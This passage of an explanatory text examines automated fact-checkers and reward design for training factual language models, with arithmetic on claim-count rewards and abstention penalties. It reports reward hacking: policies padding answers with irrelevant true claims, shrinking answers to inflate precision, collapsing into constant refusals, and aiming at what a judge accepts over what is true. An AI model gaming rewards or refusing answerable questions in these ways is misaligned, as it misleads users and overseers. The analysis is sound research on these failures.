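An automated fact-checker replaces annotators as the judge of facts and can supply a reward directly. SAFE, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2024, shows the usual steps. A language model first splits an answer into single claims. For example, it splits the storm story into the claims that the cable carried messages for nearly two years, that a storm snapped it, and that this happened in 1860. The model then rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "it" with "the first transatlantic telegraph cable", and drops claims irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it sends queries to Google Search and decides whether the results support the claim.

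The researchers compared SAFE with human annotators on about 16,000 claims from an earlier project on biographies. The two agreed on 72%. The researchers then looked up 100 of the disputed claims with full internet access, and sided with SAFE on 76 and with the annotators on 19. If SAFE and the annotators were right wherever they agreed, SAFE was correct on about 93% of the claims and the annotators on about 77%. Those figures are upper limits, because both could have been wrong on some of the claims they agreed on.

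The comparison favoured SAFE in that the annotators had worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could search the whole web. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore, a later checker, and found that passages from a person's Wikipedia article supported only about two fifths of the biographical claims that a web search supported. Some of the annotators' apparent mistakes may therefore have been accurate reports of what Wikipedia contained.

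Amatya and colleagues also tested VeriScore against human judgement. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It gives a true claim the same label as a false one when its search finds no support. If a developer used such a checker as the reward, an accurate sentence about the retired schoolteacher would score no better than an invented one, and the policy would learn to stick to facts that are easy to find online.

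### What models learned from automated rewards

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five published methods for training models to be more factual, but could not reproduce any in full. When they applied each method to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, none improved it substantially. They attribute this to rewards that favoured length, format or brevity.

The main term of one reward, from a method they call FactGRPO, is

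$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $S$ is the number that the evidence supports. An answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 8/11, or 0.73. If the policy adds ten true claims that have nothing to do with the question, the score rises to 18/21, or 0.86. The reward has a separate term for relevance, but it was too weak to prevent this. Of FactGRPO's biographies, 36% contained true but irrelevant claims.

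The study shows convincingly that the reward rises with irrelevant claims, but it is less clear that training taught the policy to add them. Among the methods that produced long biographies, between 36% and 46% of each method's biographies contained irrelevant claims, and FactGRPO's rate was at the bottom of that range.

A model can have the highest precision, the average share of claims with support, while saying very little. FAITH used a reward designed for short questions with a gold answer. When the model trained with it wrote biographies, they shrank to a sentence with an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 from the untrained model. Its precision was still the highest, at 37% compared with the untrained model's 35%. KnowRL, which also used a reward for short questions, produced the most claims in its biographies but had the lowest precision, 28%.

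More accurate answers could also be less helpful. Amatya and colleagues applied a method called FLAME to a larger model and reproduced its improvement in accuracy. But the model's answers won 38% of helpfulness comparisons against those of an ordinarily trained model, far below the published 51%.

The failures to reproduce are not conclusive. The shared comparison used one small model, trained each method once and had smaller budgets than the original papers. One run of FactGRPO used a tenth of the published amount of training. The measurements were also unstable. When VeriScore was run twice, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. These limitations don't affect the arithmetic of the rewards.

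### Choosing sources and dates for a fact-checker

A checker's verdict depends on where and when the checker looks for evidence. Niwa and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. They fixed a date for each verdict and limited the evidence to 1,397 approved web domains. These included the sites of Japanese government bodies, universities, members of the national newspaper association and listed companies, as well as sites that Wikipedia often cites. They excluded two fact-checking sites so that a model couldn't copy their verdicts.

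Fixing the date allows separate labels to record that "nobody knows the cause" was a good answer about the depot explosion in March but not in November. The answers to 46% of the benchmark's questions could change over time.

Niwa and colleagues also labelled claims by importance. All six language models they tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details, though the gap was statistically significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the details. Details were also about two and a half times as common, so an average over all claims mostly measures accuracy on details. If that average is used as a reward, an answer can score well even when it gets the main point wrong. For example, one answer in the benchmark said that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, which is false, and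 correctly added that the number is 119. Those two claims would average 50% accuracy, even though the user asked only about the cost.

Automated checkers can also be influenced by an answer as a whole, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of their annotators. One open Japanese model labelled 54% of claims as supported when it was given only the claim and the deciding passage. This rose to 93% when it was also given the question and the full answer, although the instructions were to judge only the claim. The two commercial models were much less affected.

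Asking a language model which answer is better, without a search, is also risky. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers, such as a reversed cause and effect, and had models repair them with or without a hint. In pairs where only the version with the hint had fixed the error, a strong AI judge preferred that version 81% of the time when a small model had written both, but only 55% of the time when a larger model had. The rest were ties or preferences for the uncorrected answer. When the larger model acted as judge, it also did worse on errors that it couldn't repair without a hint (72% compared with 88%). A model judge is therefore less reliable on mistakes that it can't find itself, as annotators are.

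For a contested claim, whoever chooses the approved sources strongly influences the verdict. On the origin of COVID-19, a list that admits all US government sites would include both the White House page asserting a laboratory leak and intelligence reports that express doubt. A list limited to virology journals would point towards an animal origin. Unlike ordinary web search, Niwa and colleagues' procedure makes the choice of sources visible before anyone judges a claim.

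### Making it worthwhile to abstain

Preference labels usually penalise refusals, and a model loses nothing by guessing on a test that gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues proposed penalising wrong answers and telling models how large the penalty is. Their proposal was for tests, but the same arithmetic works for a reward.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $k$ and an abstention earns 0. A policy that is right with probability $p$ expects

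$$p-k(1-p)$$

from answering. This is more than zero when $p>k/(1+k)$. To make the policy answer only when its confidence is above a threshold $t$, the developer sets $k/(1+k)=t$, which gives

$$k=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. A developer might want the highest threshold for questions about lisinopril and the lowest for a pub quiz.

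KnowRL contains such a threshold in another form. Its reward is 2 for a correct answer, 1 for an explicit abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $2p-(1-p)>1$, so the threshold is two thirds. This is equivalent to a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer when a correct answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0.

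Applying that penalty to Amatya and colleagues' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, changes which method looks best. The figures are per 100 questions.

| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.4 | 81.2 | 15.4 | 3.4 | −27.4 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 11.7 | 3.2 | −20.2 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 14.6 | 3.2 | −26.0 |
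| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 41.4 | 53.4 | 5.2 | −101.6 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 0 | 95.1 | 4.9 | −185.3 |

FactGRPO has the most correct answers because it guesses more. With the penalty, FLAME scores highest, but all five score below zero, so a model that always abstained would beat them. Some of Amatya and colleagues' attempts to train KnowRL collapsed into constant refusals. Always refusing is close to the best strategy under this reward for a model that seldom knows the answer, so the training questions need to include enough that the model can answer.

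Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built preference labels that reward abstention only when it is justified. They took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and supplied ten passages with each. In some versions they removed the passage that contained the answer, along with related ones. Abstention was preferred if the passage was missing, and an attempted answer was preferred if it was present. Because the researchers had removed the evidence themselves, nobody had to judge whether a question was answerable. A language model still labelled each response, and a fixed rule turned those labels into preferences. Training on a mixture of legal and general examples raised reward models' accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points. The gain depended on balancing the lengths of the answers, since refusals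 are usually short and a reward model can learn to reward brevity instead of caution.

An abstention reward still needs someone to decide which answers are wrong, and mistakes in that decision shift the confidence threshold for answering. Suppose the developer sets a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, which gives a threshold of 75%, and uses a checker that accepts 80% of true answers and 10% of false ones. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is true, the chance of acceptance is $0.1+0.7p$. The policy gains from answering only if this is above 75%, so it has to be about 93% sure. If the checker accepted only 70% of true answers, the policy would do best never to answer.

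On a contested claim, the policy learns to estimate how likely the judge is to accept its answer, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be true. If the judge is a randomly chosen annotator and 62% of annotators accept claim X, the policy should assert X under a threshold of 50% and abstain under a threshold of 75%, regardless of the evidence. Franzone and colleagues' design covers present or missing evidence but has no category for conflicting evidence. For the Falkland Islands, the developer would first have to decide whether "Britain administers them and Argentina claims them" counts as a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, which would score 1, −3 or 0 respectively under the same penalty.
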